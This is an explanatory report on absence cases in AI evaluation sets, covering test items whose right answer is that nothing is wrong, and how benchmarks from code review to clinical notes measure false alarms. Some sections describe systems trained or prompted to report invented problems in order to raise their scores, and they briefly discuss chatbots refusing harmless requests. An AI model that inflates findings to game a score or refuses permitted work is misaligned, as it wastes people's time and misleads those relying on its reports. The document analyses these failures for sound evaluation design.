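# Absence cases in AI evaluation sets: measuring whether a system reports problems where there are none

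## What an absence case is and what it tests

An absence case is a test item whose correct answer is that nothing is wrong. People use AI systems to look for bugs in code, errors in medical notes, gaps in proofs, faults in networks and hidden behaviour in other AI models. Absence cases measure how often such a system reports a problem that does not exist.

In a simple example from code review, a tester gives a system a short Python function that is supposed to return the median of a non-empty list of numbers, with the request "List the bugs in this function". The function sorts a copy of the list, then returns the middle value if the length is odd and the mean of the two middle values if it is even. This is correct, so the right output is an empty list. Suppose the system instead reports that the function reorders the caller's list. That sounds like something an experienced reviewer would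 catch, and it would be a real bug if the function sorted the list in place, but the function sorts a copy. A developer who believes the report will lose time and may rewrite working code.

### Items, outcomes and rates

An evaluation set is a fixed collection of test items, each with a recorded correct answer. A defect item contains at least one known problem, which the testers either planted or found in it. An absence case (or clean item) contains none. Each problem a system reports is a finding, and one item can receive several. A false finding describes a problem that does not exist.

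Each item has one of four outcomes. Reporting a problem is a hit on a defect item and a false alarm on an absence case. Reporting nothing is a miss on a defect item and a correct clearance on an absence case. The running example is two invented systems tested on the same 100 defect items and 100 absence cases. System A reports a problem on 95 defect items and 60 absence cases, and system B reports one on 70 defect items and 10 absence cases.

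| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct clearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 5 | 60 | 40 |
| System B | 70 | 30 | 10 | 90 |

The tester decides how many defect items and absence cases go into the set, so the number of hits determines the number of misses, and the number of false alarms determines the number of correct clearances. Two numbers therefore contain all the information in the four counts, as Ashby and Wenger (2023) point out in *Statistical Decision Theory* for experiments of this kind. The detection rate (also called recall, sensitivity or true-positive rate) is the share of defect items on which the system reports a problem. The false-alarm rate (which many papers call the false-positive rate) is the share of absence cases on which the system reports a problem.

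Precision is the share of reported problems that are real. It is calculated from results on items with and without defects, so it depends on the base rate, the share of all items that contain a defect. If a system's detection rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, its precision will be lower where defects are rarer. The testers set the base rate in the example to one half, but the rate in a company's code or a hospital's notes may be very different.

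Scoring each item by whether the system reported anything can overstate how many defects it detects. Suppose a function has an off-by-one error in its loop, and the system misses the error but wrongly complains about the return type. This method would count a hit, although the only finding is false. Careful testers therefore require the finding to match the known defect, and some compute the detection rate over known defects instead of items. An absence case has no known defect to match, so any finding is false if the item really is clean.

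Papers differ in which class they call positive. People who build bug detectors usually treat the bug as the positive class, so a complaint about sound code is a false positive. People who build proof checkers, or tools that check whether code conforms to its specification, often treat "correct" as the positive class, so the rejection of a valid proof is a false negative. In both cases the tool has found fault with sound work. This report calls that mistake a false alarm, whatever label the original paper uses.

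### Catch trials and empty displays

Experimental psychologists faced this problem well before software evaluators did. To find the faintest sound a person can hear, an experimenter plays weak tones and has the listener press "yes" or "no". Galanter (1978), in *Applications of Two-Parameter Decision Theories in Psychology*, considers what happens when every trial has a tone, as might be the case in a hearing examination. A listener who knows this may press "yes" every time, so the experimenter can't tell good hearing from a habit of saying yes. Earlier experimenters had added occasional catch trials, with false or misleading stimuli, to expose listeners who misunderstood the instructions or were faking. Galanter calls these procedures "primarily defensive" because they helped the experimenter decide which data to keep. He instead proposes leaving the tone out of a fixed share of the trials,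 say half, in an irregular order. The experimenter can then measure how often the listener answers "yes" when there is a tone and, separately, how often when there is none.

The two numbers matter because a listener can start saying "yes" more often without hearing any better. In data Galanter and a colleague collected in 1967, the signal stayed the same while the payments varied. When a hit earned a lot and a false alarm cost little, listeners said "yes" more often, and hits and false alarms rose together along a single curve. Psychologists therefore treat discrimination, how well a listener tells tone from silence, as separate from the reporting threshold, how much evidence the listener needs before pressing "yes". The vocabulary of hits, misses and false alarms seems to be older than these experiments. Ashby and Wenger trace it to the Second World War, when crews had to decide, for example,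 whether to drop a depth charge on what might be an enemy submarine. The fourth outcome is usually called a "correct rejection" in that tradition, but "correct clearance" is safer in AI testing, where rejecting a proof or a patch means finding fault with it.

Searching a picture resembles code review more than listening for a tone does, because the observer has many places to look. The counterpart of an absence case is a target-absent trial, in which the display does not contain the object the observer is looking for. According to *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments*, a standard study might show the target on 50% of trials, and people are generally more accurate when it is absent. The tutorial's likely explanation is that "no" is nearly always the right answer for any single object. With 16 objects in each display and a target in half the displays, each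 object has only about a 3% chance of being the target. The same arithmetic applies to the lines of a long source file, but a language model may not behave like a human observer.

An even mix of cases with and without problems can also distort results. Observers miss far more targets when targets are rare, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* recounts, and most earlier search experiments had put a target on 50% or even 100% of trials. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this with expert mammogram readers. Over nine months they added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workflow of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases as a single set, half of it positive. The miss rate for the same cancers had been much higher in the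 clinic. For people, at least, the proportion of positive cases in a test affects how many they miss, so an error rate measured on an evenly split set may not hold in use.

### From security scanners to reading comprehension

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, applied the same idea to tools that scan web applications for vulnerabilities. It released the first version of its Benchmark in April 2015, and the documentation credits the military and medical tradition of evaluating detectors. Each test case is a small Java program that contains either one real vulnerability or a harmless imitation of one. In an early case with a real vulnerability, the program puts the value of a browser cookie into a directory query without checking it. The second release, a month after the first, ensured that every vulnerability category had both real and harmless cases; harmless cases are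 needed to calculate a false-alarm rate. Version 1.2 has 2,740 cases in eleven categories.

The OWASP Benchmark's documentation explains why it includes harmless cases with the example of a tool that flags every line of code. Such a tool finds every vulnerability but, in OWASP's words, "adds no value". A tool that reports nothing is just as useless, and one that flips a coin will flag half the real cases and half the harmless ones. The Benchmark therefore subtracts a tool's false-alarm rate from its detection rate, which gives all three tools a score of zero. OWASP concedes that most of its cases are considerably simpler than real applications, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a tool will perform on a large codebase. The published answer key labels each harmless case a "false positive" before any tool has run, so readers could confuse this type of test case with a tool's mistake.

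SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, also includes absence cases. In the previous version, every question had its answer somewhere in the paragraph. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) describes this as a root cause of misleadingly high scores, because a system only had to pick the phrase that seemed most related to the question and never had to check that the paragraph supported it. For the new version, paid crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that the paragraphs could not answer. Each question had to fit the topic, and its paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer of the right type. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which is the tempting wrong answer.

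In the test set, 4,332 of the 8,862 questions had no answer. The best system of the time scored 66.3 out of 100 on F1, which here gives partial credit for overlapping words. The same design had scored 85.8 on the older version, and human readers scored 89.5 on the new one. A program that declined every question would have scored 48.9, so an even mix can also make a system that never answers look better than it is. About half of the wrong answers that systems gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched the tempting phrase. The systems are long obsolete, but the design has lasted better, particularly the rule that an item with nothing to find should look like an item with something to find. When Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the supposedly unanswerable questions, they found that 7% had an answer, a flaw that recurs in later sets.

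### Deleted text, unanswerable questions and refusals

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) has the name closest to "absence case", but it tests whether language models can find what is missing from a document. It gives them the original and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers deleted, and asks them to list the deleted parts. The 4,302 items are poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. An absence case has no defect, but a deleted line is a kind of defect, so these are defect items and the right answer lists the deletions.

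The task was hard for the models of early 2025. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, averaged 71.2 on F1, which combines precision and detection rate, and no model scored above 40 on the code changes. Three of the models also took a reverse test, in which the researchers inserted stray text from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines. These models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code. Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the transformer's attention mechanism, which can attend to a token that is present but has no token to attend to at a gap. In support, they found that scores rose when they marked each gap with a placeholder, from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The task measures whether a model notices omissions, so a model could do well on it and still invent bugs in sound code.

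Both kinds of test are designed to account for over-reporting. A model could name every deleted line by copying out the whole original document, so Fu and colleagues chose F1, which penalises the extra lines. But this works only when some lines have been deleted. In a true absence case, where nothing has been deleted, a single wrongly listed line gives a score of zero, and the correct empty answer has no defined score because it gives zero divided by zero. The researchers were also somewhat surprised that models scored worse when fewer lines were missing, and they suggest that scattered gaps are harder to trace than long ones. Part of the effect may simply be that the same number of false findings lowers F1 more when there are fewer real deletions.

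Unanswerable questions, such as those in SQuAD 2.0, are closer to absence cases, but they call for a different response. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced SelfAware, a set of 2,337 answerable questions and 1,032 that three analysts independently judged to have no answer. A system should respond to those 1,032 by admitting that it cannot know, whereas it should say that the median function has no bug, which it can determine by reading the code. A reviewer who replies "I cannot tell whether this function has a bug" avoids a false finding but has not cleared the function. A system could learn to admit ignorance about open questions in science and still report bugs in every function it reads, or it could learn to recognize correct code and still claim to know the answers to open questions.

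Tests of over-refusal count how often a chatbot turns down harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Their statistics resemble those of a test with absence cases, with harmful requests in place of defect items and harmless ones in place of absence cases. But the user asked the chatbot for help, not for a report on the request, and a refusal may reflect a cautious policy as much as a mistaken belief about the request. If the system under test is instead a filter that flags harmful prompts, a harmless prompt is an absence case in the full sense, because the filter's output is a report about the prompt.

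## Why a test set full of defects rewards systems that always report one

Suppose the testers in the running example drop the 100 absence cases and keep the 100 defect items. System A now scores 95 and system B scores 70, so A looks better. The scores no longer reflect the false alarms, 60 from A and 10 from B. A program that prints "there is a bug" without reading the code would score 100 out of 100 and beat both systems.

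When every item has a defect, a system can only score a hit or a miss. A system that ignores the items and reports a problem on a random share of them will score that share, so it does best by always reporting. Lowering the reporting threshold also helps a system that does read the items. It keeps all its earlier hits and may add more, so its score can rise but not fall. Calculating precision by item doesn't help, because every flagged item contains a defect. Precision is therefore 100% for any system that reports anything, and F1 depends only on the detection rate.

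*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) describes NIKA, a benchmark in which every emulated network contains a known fault, such as a failed link or a misconfigured router. The agent must first classify the network as normal or anomalous. On a subset of 150 incidents, GPT-5 answered correctly 89% of the time, GPT-5-mini 74% and the smaller GPT-OSS:20B 19%. A program that always printed "anomalous" would have scored 100%. A fixed answer would not work on the harder tasks, where GPT-5 identified the faulty component in 68.7% of cases and the root cause in 55.3%. Wang and colleagues say the first task matters because operators must separate false alerts from real ones, but NIKA has no healthy networks to test that. Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) add healthy networks in *FaulT-Bench* for this reason.

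### Requiring the right location or explanation

Many testers ask a system to locate a problem and explain its effect. Greptile, which sells an AI code reviewer, did this in *AI Code Review Benchmarks* (2025), which several competitors have since reused. It took 50 real bug fixes from five open-source projects, traced each bug to the change that had introduced it, and resubmitted that change as a pull request (a proposed change awaiting review). A tool caught the bug only if it commented on the faulty code and explained the impact, so "there is a bug" would not be enough. But each pull request had one bug that counted, and false positives "did not affect the catch rate", so a tool could leave forty comments without lowering its score. Greptile's own product had the highest catch rate, 82%, ahead of Bugbot with 58%.

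More comments give a tool more chances to describe the known bug. If each comment has an independent 10% chance of describing it, five comments will catch it 41% of the time and twenty will catch it 88% of the time. Real comments overlap, so the gain is smaller in practice. A tool also needs some skill for each comment to have a reasonable chance. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) ran Semgrep, a scanner that matches code against prewritten patterns, on web applications with 30 known access-control vulnerabilities, and none of its 6,398 findings described any of them. Requiring a match therefore stops a tool from succeeding by volume alone, but a tool with some ability to locate bugs can still gain by listing more candidates.

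Another vendor, Tenki, says its tool catches more bugs "by commenting more". Tenki's *Benchmarking AI code reviewers* counts 122 bugs in Greptile's 50 pull requests and reports that Tenki's tool caught 84, while Greptile and Devin caught 44 each. Tenki reports a precision of 0.30 for its tool, so about seven in ten of its findings matched no known bug. These vendor scores also depend heavily on who runs the test. Greptile's tool scored 45% when Augment Code tested it on the same five projects, according to *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* (Jai, 2026), which was written for the competing vendor DeepSource.

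AI peer review shows a similar pattern. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it, and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. An AI judge then checked which findings corresponded to a planted error. These are some of the results:

| System | Planted errors caught | Findings reported |
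|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

Litvak points out that systems that caught more errors generally reported more findings. Reporting more findings may itself lead to more catches, or better systems may notice more real problems. Volume is not the only factor, since GPT-5.5 without reasoning reported 192 more findings than with high reasoning but caught five fewer errors. The best system reported about 51 findings per paper and caught about seven planted errors in each. The other findings could be real flaws, because the papers had problems before Litvak altered them, or they could be invented. Litvak acknowledges not measuring false positives and adds that these models do produce fake errors when they review papers.

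Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they missed were all deletions, including the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Combining systems can never lower the score on a test set like this, however many false findings the extra systems add, though it may well be a good way to find errors.

### The same judge on altered and unaltered notes

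In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) ran an AI judge on clinical notes with and without planted errors, so their results show how much a test with only planted errors can miss. Clinical notes are the written records of patients' visits, and doctors who use AI software to draft them often complain that it puts material in the wrong section. The researchers took 40 expert-written notes from a public collection and planted one misplaced sentence at a time. They moved part of the treatment plan into the patient's history or part of the history into the plan, or they put a symptom or test result in the physical examination. Some notes lacked the sections needed for some of these changes, so there were 126 altered notes in total.

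The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its only criterion was the complaint "Content is in the wrong section of the note." It had to quote each offending sentence, and a quotation counted as a hit only if it overlapped the planted text. The judge found the planted text in all 126 altered notes, but it also flagged 28 of the 40 unaltered notes (70%). On average it flagged 1.68 sentences in an altered note and 1.60 in an unaltered one. At least one of the 1.68 was the planted sentence, so the judge must have flagged fewer other sentences when a note contained a planted error. It may tend to return one or two sentences whatever the note contains, although the experiment did not test this.

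Gupta and colleagues then replaced the complaint with narrower checks, a step they call objectification. Each check is a question about one pair of sections, put to the model in a separate call. In one, the model is asked whether any sentence in the history contains a plan or a definitive diagnosis, and told that symptoms and quotations from the patient are acceptable there. The checks found 109 of the 126 planted sentences. Eleven of the 17 misses occurred because one check did not cover the text after a particular heading. The individual checks flagged between 2% and 26% of the unaltered notes.

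On the altered notes alone, the bare complaint would have beaten the rewritten checks by 126 to 109. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate reverses the order, giving the complaint 0.30 and the rewritten checks 0.72 (calculated on three of the four kinds of planted error). The complaint does worse partly because it doesn't specify what belongs where. Half of the 64 sentences it flagged in unaltered notes were of kinds that the rewritten rules allow in the history, such as family history or symptoms the patient does not have.

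The rewritten checks also had more elaborate prompts, so the researchers compared the two versions again, giving both the same procedure, rules and examples. The broad question's false-alarm rate on Gemini fell to 38%, which means much of the original difference came from the more elaborate prompts. Individually, the narrow questions still did better, averaging 18%. The pattern was the same on GPT-4.1 (53% for the broad question and 22% for the narrow ones) and Qwen3-Next-80B (51% and 23%).

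But each additional question is another chance for a false alarm. When a flag on any narrow question was enough to fail a note, Gemini failed 47% of the unaltered notes, GPT-4.1 failed 55% and Qwen failed 62%. The single broad question was therefore better for identifying which notes had a problem on all three models, although the narrow questions were better for identifying which rule a sentence had broken.

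The unaltered notes contained errors of their own, so the false-alarm rates are probably too high. Clinicians reviewed all 40 and found an invented statement in 32, a missing fact in every one, and misplaced sentences in 16. The planted errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones. The rewritten checks found only 13% of the misplaced sentences the clinicians had marked. Most of the marked sentences were plans that belonged in the assessment, a kind of error the researchers had not planted.

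### Choosing prompts and training models on defects alone

The effect grows when developers use such a set to improve a system. A developer who tried both of Gupta's prompts on the altered notes and kept the one with more hits would keep the bare complaint. After many rounds of this, the system may report far more problems and be no better at telling good work from bad.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice of prompt can raise both the number of bugs an agent finds and the number of comments it makes. A "lights-off" software factory is one in which AI writes and reviews code with little or no human supervision. The researchers built CRBugBench, a set of 1,800 code changes that each contain a bug people later confirmed. They measure how often the bug is among an agent's top comments, for example its first five. This limit reduces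 the reward for making many comments, since a twentieth comment can't improve the score. But an agent that makes only two comments still gives up three more chances to match the bug.

The default prompt asks for important findings only. On bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 2.7 comments with this prompt and included the bug in its top five comments 70.0% of the time. A prompt that encouraged comprehensive findings raised these figures to 4.4 comments and 75.5%. Claude Opus 5 already averaged 5.8 comments with the default prompt. The comprehensive prompt raised this to 9.3, but the model's top-five score barely changed, from 79.6% to 79.9%. This is consistent with part of Opus 4.8's gain having come from filling empty places in its top five, although Opus 5 may also have already been searching more thoroughly. Yang and colleagues recommend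 comprehensive prompts for large, mixed changes, but they did not measure how many of the extra comments were correct.

Training on the score should have a stronger effect. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. On a set where every item has a defect, an empty report always scores zero, so training will make empty reports rarer. Suppose the score gives one point for a real finding and deducts *c* points for a false one. A finding with probability *p* of being real gains *p* points on average and loses (1 − *p*)*c*, so it is worth reporting only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 1, the finding must be more likely real than not. If *c* is 0, as it is on this set, any finding with a chance of being real is worth reporting. Listeners in Galanter's hearing experiments similarly said "yes" more often when false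 alarms were penalized less.

### The case for testing only on known defects

Researchers have good reason to use these sets, because confirming that code has no defects is hard. Duarte and colleagues test their system, ABSENTIA, on applications with a median of 151,000 lines of code. Any of these may contain undisclosed vulnerabilities, and the paper concludes that "safe code therefore cannot be enumerated". A finding that matches no known defect may still be correct. Tenki counted 122 bugs where Greptile had scored 50, which suggests how often this could happen. Yang and colleagues similarly object to benchmarks that treat human review comments as the full list of problems, because these penalize an AI reviewer for noticing something the humans missed.

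A detection rate on known bugs is still useful. In CRBugBench's open-source tasks, the best agent had the known bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Even without absence cases, the misses are good evidence that an unsupervised agent would let real bugs through. But a high detection rate can't show that an agent is safe to leave unsupervised. Yang and colleagues warn that their results measure the recovery of known bugs and not overall usefulness, yet they also say the evidence supports "lights-off" (unsupervised) operation for narrow, low-consequence changes. In that setting, another agent would presumably act on the review comments, and a detection rate doesn't measure how much sound code it would rewrite because of false ones.

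The defence is right that testers can't treat every unmatched finding in real code as false, but they can still measure false alarms. They can estimate a false-alarm rate from a sample of items that someone has good reason to call clean. They don't need a list of all safe code, just as they don't need a list of all bugs to estimate a detection rate.

Duarte and colleagues partly do this. They run each tool on the application before and after developers fixed the known vulnerability, and give full credit only if the tool reports it before the fix and not after. ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 vulnerabilities but scored 17 under this stricter rule. A system that reported the same vulnerability in both versions would get no credit. However, the fixed version is only known to be free of that one vulnerability, so a tool's other findings don't affect its score. ABSENTIA makes about 77 findings per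 application.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 check a sample of the rest against the code, and it confirmed 50.8%. In a smaller sample of ABSENTIA's findings, a human security reviewer confirmed 42%, while Claude had confirmed 50%. The researchers also ran the system without the step in which the agent must state which security property the code broke and what request would exploit it. Without this step, the system made 119 findings per application and detected 18 vulnerabilities. The full system made a third fewer findings and detected one more vulnerability, so a test that measured only detection would have shown almost no difference between the two versions.

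They also tested ABSENTIA on the OWASP Benchmark, which includes harmless cases. It detected 85% of the vulnerabilities in the Python version and all of them in the Java version, with false-alarm rates of 42% and 62%. They argue that a reviewer only loses the time it takes to dismiss a false alarm, whereas a missed vulnerability stays in the application. That is reasonable for a single finding, but it assumes the reviewer will keep reading carefully after dozens of false ones. It is also sometimes possible to reduce both kinds of error at once. When the researchers replaced ABSENTIA's model with Claude Sonnet 5 on the Python cases, at 6.2 times the cost, detection rose from 85% to 95% and false alarms fell from 42% to 14%. A test set made only of vulnerabilities would have missed most of that improvement.

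## How absence cases are built

Testers get clean items in six main ways. Each gives a different reason to believe that nothing is wrong with an item, and each can leave clues that let a system pick out the clean items without checking them for problems.

### Repaired twins

A repaired twin comes from a defect that someone has already fixed. The tester uses the version before the fix as a defect item and the version after it as an absence case. The two are almost identical, so a system that responds only to the topic or general look of the code will give the same answer to both.

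Software projects keep old versions of their code, which makes it easy to collect pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built the PrimeVul set from C and C++ functions that developers had changed to fix security problems. They counted a function as vulnerable if it was the only one the fix changed, or if the public database entry for the vulnerability pointed to it. They then matched each vulnerable function with its patched version and kept the 5,480 pairs whose two versions shared at least 80% of their text.

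The labelling rules matter because a security fix often changes harmless code too. Older collections marked every function changed in a fix as vulnerable, and manual checks found that only 25% to 60% of these labels were right. Labels from the two PrimeVul rules were right 86% and 92% of the time. If the "before" version was never vulnerable, both versions are absence cases, and a system that correctly clears the first one loses credit. Ding and colleagues also ignored spaces and line breaks when comparing versions. One older collection contained identical functions with opposite labels.

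The C function below adds a newly received piece of text to a message. It is simplified from an example in Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*.

```c
/* message already holds a complete string of len characters */
static char *message;
static unsigned short len;        /* the patch changes this to size_t */

void append(const char *piece) {
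    len += strlen(piece);
    message = erealloc(message, len + 1);
    strcat(message, piece);
}
```

An `unsigned short` normally holds numbers up to 65,535 and then starts again from zero. Suppose the message has 65,530 characters and a piece of 12 arrives. The length becomes 6 instead of 65,542, so the program reserves only 7 bytes, and `strcat`, which copies the new piece onto the end of the old text, writes outside the reserved memory. The patch changes one word, making the length a `size_t`, which can hold far larger numbers, so the program reserves enough memory.

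The patched version still looks suspicious. `strcat` doesn't check whether there is room, and security reviewers have long distrusted it. The standard function `realloc` returns a null pointer when memory runs out, and passing that to `strcat` would usually crash the program. GPT-4o reported this problem in the patched function. But this project uses its own function, `erealloc`, which stops the program with an error message if it can't get the memory, so `strcat` never receives a null pointer. The code above doesn't show this. Ding and colleagues concede that asking about a single function may be "asking an impossible question", and Li and colleagues argue that even human experts couldn't judge this function reliably without seeing the rest of the code.

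For a fair test, the patched version of a code sample should include the surrounding code that a reviewer would need. Li and colleagues built 2,000 pairs with this context, and the best model they tested, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67% accuracy. In most of the false alarms, the model identified the patch but wrongly labeled it incomplete.

As in the before-and-after test by Duarte and colleagues, the patch is good evidence only that the known vulnerability is gone. The manual checks on PrimeVul covered functions labelled vulnerable but not the patched versions. Many patches also add a check or a comment about the fix, and a system could learn to use these as clues, for example by treating any function with many checks as safe. A model may also remember a well-known patch from its training data.

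With two worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4 called both versions vulnerable in 72% of PrimeVul's test pairs and judged both correctly in 5%. Random guessing would get both right about a quarter of the time. Testing only the vulnerable versions would have shown a respectable detection rate of 77%, but not the 73% false-alarm rate on the patched versions. GPT-3.5 called both versions safe in 78% of pairs.

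Researchers still use the set. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses 187 of its pairs, on the reasoning that a model that understands the code should flag the vulnerable version and clear the patched one. Newer systems do better on such pairs but still get most of them wrong. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and Macho (2026) let an agent explore the whole repository before judging a function. With Claude Opus 5.5, the agent classified 42.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 33.8% for the best earlier method. The models they tried confirmed a supposed vulnerability in 23% to 61% of the patched functions.

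### Clean originals

A tester can also start with sound material, plant errors in a copy and keep the untouched version as the absence case. Gupta and colleagues did this with clinical notes, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does it with scientific papers, using 15 untouched versions in each of two fields.

The tester knows exactly which errors were added to the altered copy, but the original may contain errors of its own. A panel in the peer-review benchmark therefore judges each complaint about an original, and only those it finds clearly false count against the system. Litvak could have added a similar test by giving the review tools the ten psychology papers in their original form. That would have taken little extra computing, though someone would have had to judge the complaints.

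Planting errors can leave traces of editing. If a language model writes the faulty sentences, their style may differ from the human text around them, and a system could flag the change in style without noticing the error. The tester can make this less likely by editing the clean copies too, for example by rewording a few sentences without changing their meaning. If the original was published, a model that has memorized it may notice that a number has changed without working out why the new one is wrong. Using recent or unpublished documents reduces that risk.

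### Natural items that someone judged clean

A third method uses ordinary work that people have reviewed without finding a problem and that nobody has repaired or altered for the test. *Sphinx*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), includes such items in a benchmark for reviewing pull requests. The benchmark has 450 buggy pull requests and 50 bug-free ones for each of five programming languages.

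Zhang and colleagues made the buggy pull requests from changes that projects had already accepted. A language model read what each change was meant to do and wrote its own version. The differences between that version and the accepted code became a checklist of points for a reviewer to raise. The checklist for a bug-free pull request has a single item, "No comment", and the prompt allows that reply.

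The clean cases make up 10% of the final score, so a tool that comments on all of them loses at most 10 points out of 100. A tool that replies "No comment" to everything scores 10. The false-alarm rate also can't be determined from the combined score. GPT-4.1 scored 34.2, which it could have reached by covering 38% of the checklist points and commenting on every clean case, or by covering 27% and commenting on none.

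Zhang and colleagues say only that the 50 clean cases are "confirmed to be bug-free". They also asked 20 reviewers to rate 30 cases from the benchmark, but a random 30 would include only about three clean ones. *SWR-Bench* (2025) explains its rule more fully. A language model reads the whole discussion of a pull request three times, and the pull request counts as clean if all three readings find no change that resulted from the review. Any comment a tool then makes on it counts as a false positive. The rule is convenient, but because reviewers miss bugs, a pull request that counts as clean may still contain some.

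Natural clean items may also differ from defective ones in ways unrelated to correctness. Reviewers probably have less to say about a three-line change than about a long one, so a tool could score well by reporting nothing on short changes. *SWR-Bench* adjusts for statistical differences between its two groups for this reason. Similarly, if a model wrote all the buggy changes and people wrote all the clean ones, a tool would only need to recognize machine-written code to score well.

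### Healthy systems with a false complaint

When an AI agent works on a running system, the tester can leave the system healthy and write a false complaint. In FaulT-Bench, Tseng and colleagues do this with tickets that report nonexistent network faults. They first check that the network works, and they document intended restrictions, such as blocked traffic between offices, that an agent might mistake for faults. FaulT-Bench also has tickets that blame the wrong device for a real fault. Without these, an agent could declare the network healthy whenever it found that a ticket was wrong.

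### Requests already satisfied

A similar method gives a coding agent an old bug report and code in which the bug no longer exists. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) introduces FixedBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the right response is to leave the code alone. The tester can follow the steps in the report and see that the bug does not occur. This is more direct evidence than a lack of comments from a reviewer, though it covers only that bug. The project's history may mention the fix. A realistic test can keep that note, since an engineer would find it useful, but a test of whether the agent tries to reproduce the bug should remove it.

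### Data with no effect

To test a system that analyses data, the tester can make a dataset with no effect to find. One way is to shuffle the labels in a drug trial that record who received the drug, so that any remaining link between the drug and recovery is due to chance. Another is to simulate a trial in which patients have the same chance of recovery whether or not they receive the drug.

The tester controls how the data are generated, so they can guarantee the absence of a real effect more firmly than the absence of problems in code or documents. But chance can still produce patterns in the data. At the usual 5% significance level, a single test will appear to show an effect in about one in twenty such datasets, and a system that makes twenty independent comparisons has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. The answer key should therefore accept a report that a difference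 exists but is no larger than chance would often produce.

Simulated data can be too tidy, with no missing values or typing errors, and a system could learn to associate tidiness with the absence of an effect. Shuffling keeps the real values but can create impossible combinations. For example, if the tester shuffles the pregnancy column instead of the treatment column, the data will list some men as pregnant.

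### Easy and hard absence cases

An easy absence case contains nothing that resembles a defect, such as a function that adds two numbers. A hard one contains something that looks wrong until the reader checks it, such as the patched `append` function. A set of easy cases can make a system look more careful than it is. Hard cases separate strong systems from weak ones better, but if the tester chose them because models get them wrong, the false-alarm rate on them is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary work.

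*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) uses this kind of adversarial selection for a grammar test in 30 languages. Three linguists per language wrote sentences to fool language models. Some had errors that models overlook, and others were correct but looked wrong. The English items involve constructions such as "it is important that he go". The linguists ran each sentence through five models and could submit it only if at least two misjudged it. Two other linguists then checked that each sentence and its label were valid, and about 83% passed. For each language, the researchers kept 50 correct and 50 incorrect sentences, mostly those that had fooled the most models.

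This procedure sets a minimum for the five models' average false-alarm rate. At least two of the five had flagged each correct sentence when the linguists submitted it, so their average rate on these sentences was at least 40% at that point. This would hold even if the same models flagged only one ordinary sentence in a thousand. Other models share some of the same weaknesses, so the procedure raises their rates too. Across the 53 models in the final evaluation, the average false-alarm rate was 46%.

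Selection affected the incorrect sentences as well, and the models detected only 44% of those. They reported an error in 45% of all sentences, and half the sentences had one, so the high false-alarm rate is not evidence of a general tendency to report errors. Burkert and colleagues conclude that the models lean towards accepting incorrect sentences. They add that in most languages the linguists had more trouble finding correct sentences that models would reject than incorrect ones that models would accept.

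To see how much the selection mattered, the researchers tested five model configurations on 541 sentences that had fooled at most one of the original five models. They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94 on these easier sentences and 0.36 on the main set, where its false-alarm rate was 42%. Even if all its mistakes on the easier sentences were false alarms, the rate there would be about 6%.

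The lower figure isn't an estimate for ordinary text either. The linguists wrote these sentences to be difficult, but the researchers then left out any that fooled two or more models. A realistic estimate needs sentences sampled from real writing by someone who hasn't seen how models judged them.

Adversarial selection can also distort comparisons between models. When Burkert and colleagues rescored every model using only the sentences that still qualified without counting the Meta model's mistakes, Meta's models gained 0.11 more than the others. The equivalent gain was about 0.07 for models from xAI and DeepSeek, and close to zero for those from Google and OpenAI.

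### Testing for shortcuts

A shortcut is any clue that separates clean items from defect items but isn't part of the defect itself. Length is the easiest shortcut to test. Burkert and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen incorrect sentence was shorter than a randomly chosen correct one. If length were unrelated to correctness, this would happen about half the time. The median across the 30 languages was 57%, but for Kinyarwanda it was 96%. The typical incorrect sentence in Kinyarwanda had 24 characters, and the typical correct one had 54. A program that labeled every short sentence incorrect would have been right on 90 of the 100 items.

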